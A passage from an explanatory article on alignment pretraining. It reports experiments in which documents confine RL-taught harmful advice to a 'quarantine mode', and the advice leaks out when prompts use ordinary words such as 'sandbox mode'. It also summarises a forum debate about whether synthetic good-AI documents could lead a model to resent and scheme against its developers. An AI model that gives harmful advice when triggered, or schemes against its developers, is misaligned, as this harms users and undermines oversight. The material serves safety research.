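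When reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice, the documents kept misconduct from spreading outside the mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed to do so in at least one.

However, the model still gave harmful advice 51% of the time when a prompt lacked the special token but mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words. The rate was 43% for "simulation mode" and 38% for "sandbox mode". A developer can prevent a model from writing the special token, but users can still type these ordinary words. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which training data will teach misconduct.

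More documents didn't reliably help either. In a separate series of models, harmful advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens but rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect negation neglect. Each document describes misconduct and limits it to one mode, and after enough documents the model may learn the misconduct more strongly than the limit.

Documents that didn't describe misconduct also produced part of the benefit. The researchers wrote one set in which quarantine mode made an AI relate everything to baking, and another in which it related everything to the Golden Gate Bridge. In a third set, the AI behaved well where it could plausibly have misbehaved, whether the mode was on or off, so these are the closest to choice-point documents. On average, the three sets reduced harmful advice by 9 percentage points and broader misconduct by 13, compared with 28 and 24 for the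 documents about misconduct.

The test trained every model to give harmful advice and then measured whether the harm stayed inside the mode. Only the documents about misconduct had prepared the models for that, so the result doesn't show that misconduct is a better subject than refusal in general. A document about misconduct also has to teach both an action and the one condition under which it is allowed, and a model that forgets the condition has learned to misbehave. A choice-point document carries less risk because the AI in it never performs the action.

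### Could a model come to distrust its makers?

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a different worry, that training a model on invented reports about good AIs could lead it to scheme against its developers. Language models are good at recognising where a text came from. A capable model might notice that its training data contained millions of these reports, which no other text ever mentions, and ask why its developers put them there. It might find an answer in stories about children who rebel when they discover that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world, or in *The Matrix*, which has a similar plot. The model might then adopt the character of the deceived child.

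The author relies partly on Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn more from definitions that carry a sign of reliability. One commenter replied that newer evidence points the other way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that asserted false facts. The models' belief in these facts did not depend on whether the documents referred to real institutions, fictional ones or none. Direct repetition of the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more than realism, although replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat.

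The author answered that the same study found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Beliefs implanted by invented documents about AI might be similarly brittle in a larger model, which would have a more detailed picture of the world. The author also pointed out that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, against 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' study. That comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 11 billion includes both good and bad documents and no single model was trained on more than about half of it, but the gap is still very large.

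Both studies measured whether models absorb what documents assert, so neither tested the worry itself. A model could absorb the documents and still resent the people who wrote them, or disbelieve the documents and not mind.

Another commenter doubted that the resentment would ever form, because a model would have to understand its own situation while reading the documents or remember them in detail later. By then it would have read many other synthetic texts and would have no obvious reason to single out the ones about good AIs. The author replied that a model could represent real and invented documents differently during pretraining, then draw on those representations once post-training had given it a character. The author also distinguishes synthetic exercises that build skills from invented texts that seem to report on the world.

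That difference could help in choosing a format. Tice and colleagues' documents include news articles and research papers about events that never happened, while a short story like example A isn't presented as true. The author admits that the evidence for the worry is weak, and nobody in the discussion offered a case of it happening. Still, as a precaution, all the participants favoured telling the model that the documents are invented and what they are for.

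The first commenter expects that this honesty would not make the documents less effective. A developer could check by training two models on the same choice-point documents, but adding a sentence to the top of each document for one model, explaining that it is an invented example of good conduct. If both models declined bad actions equally often, the developer would have little reason to leave the sentence out.
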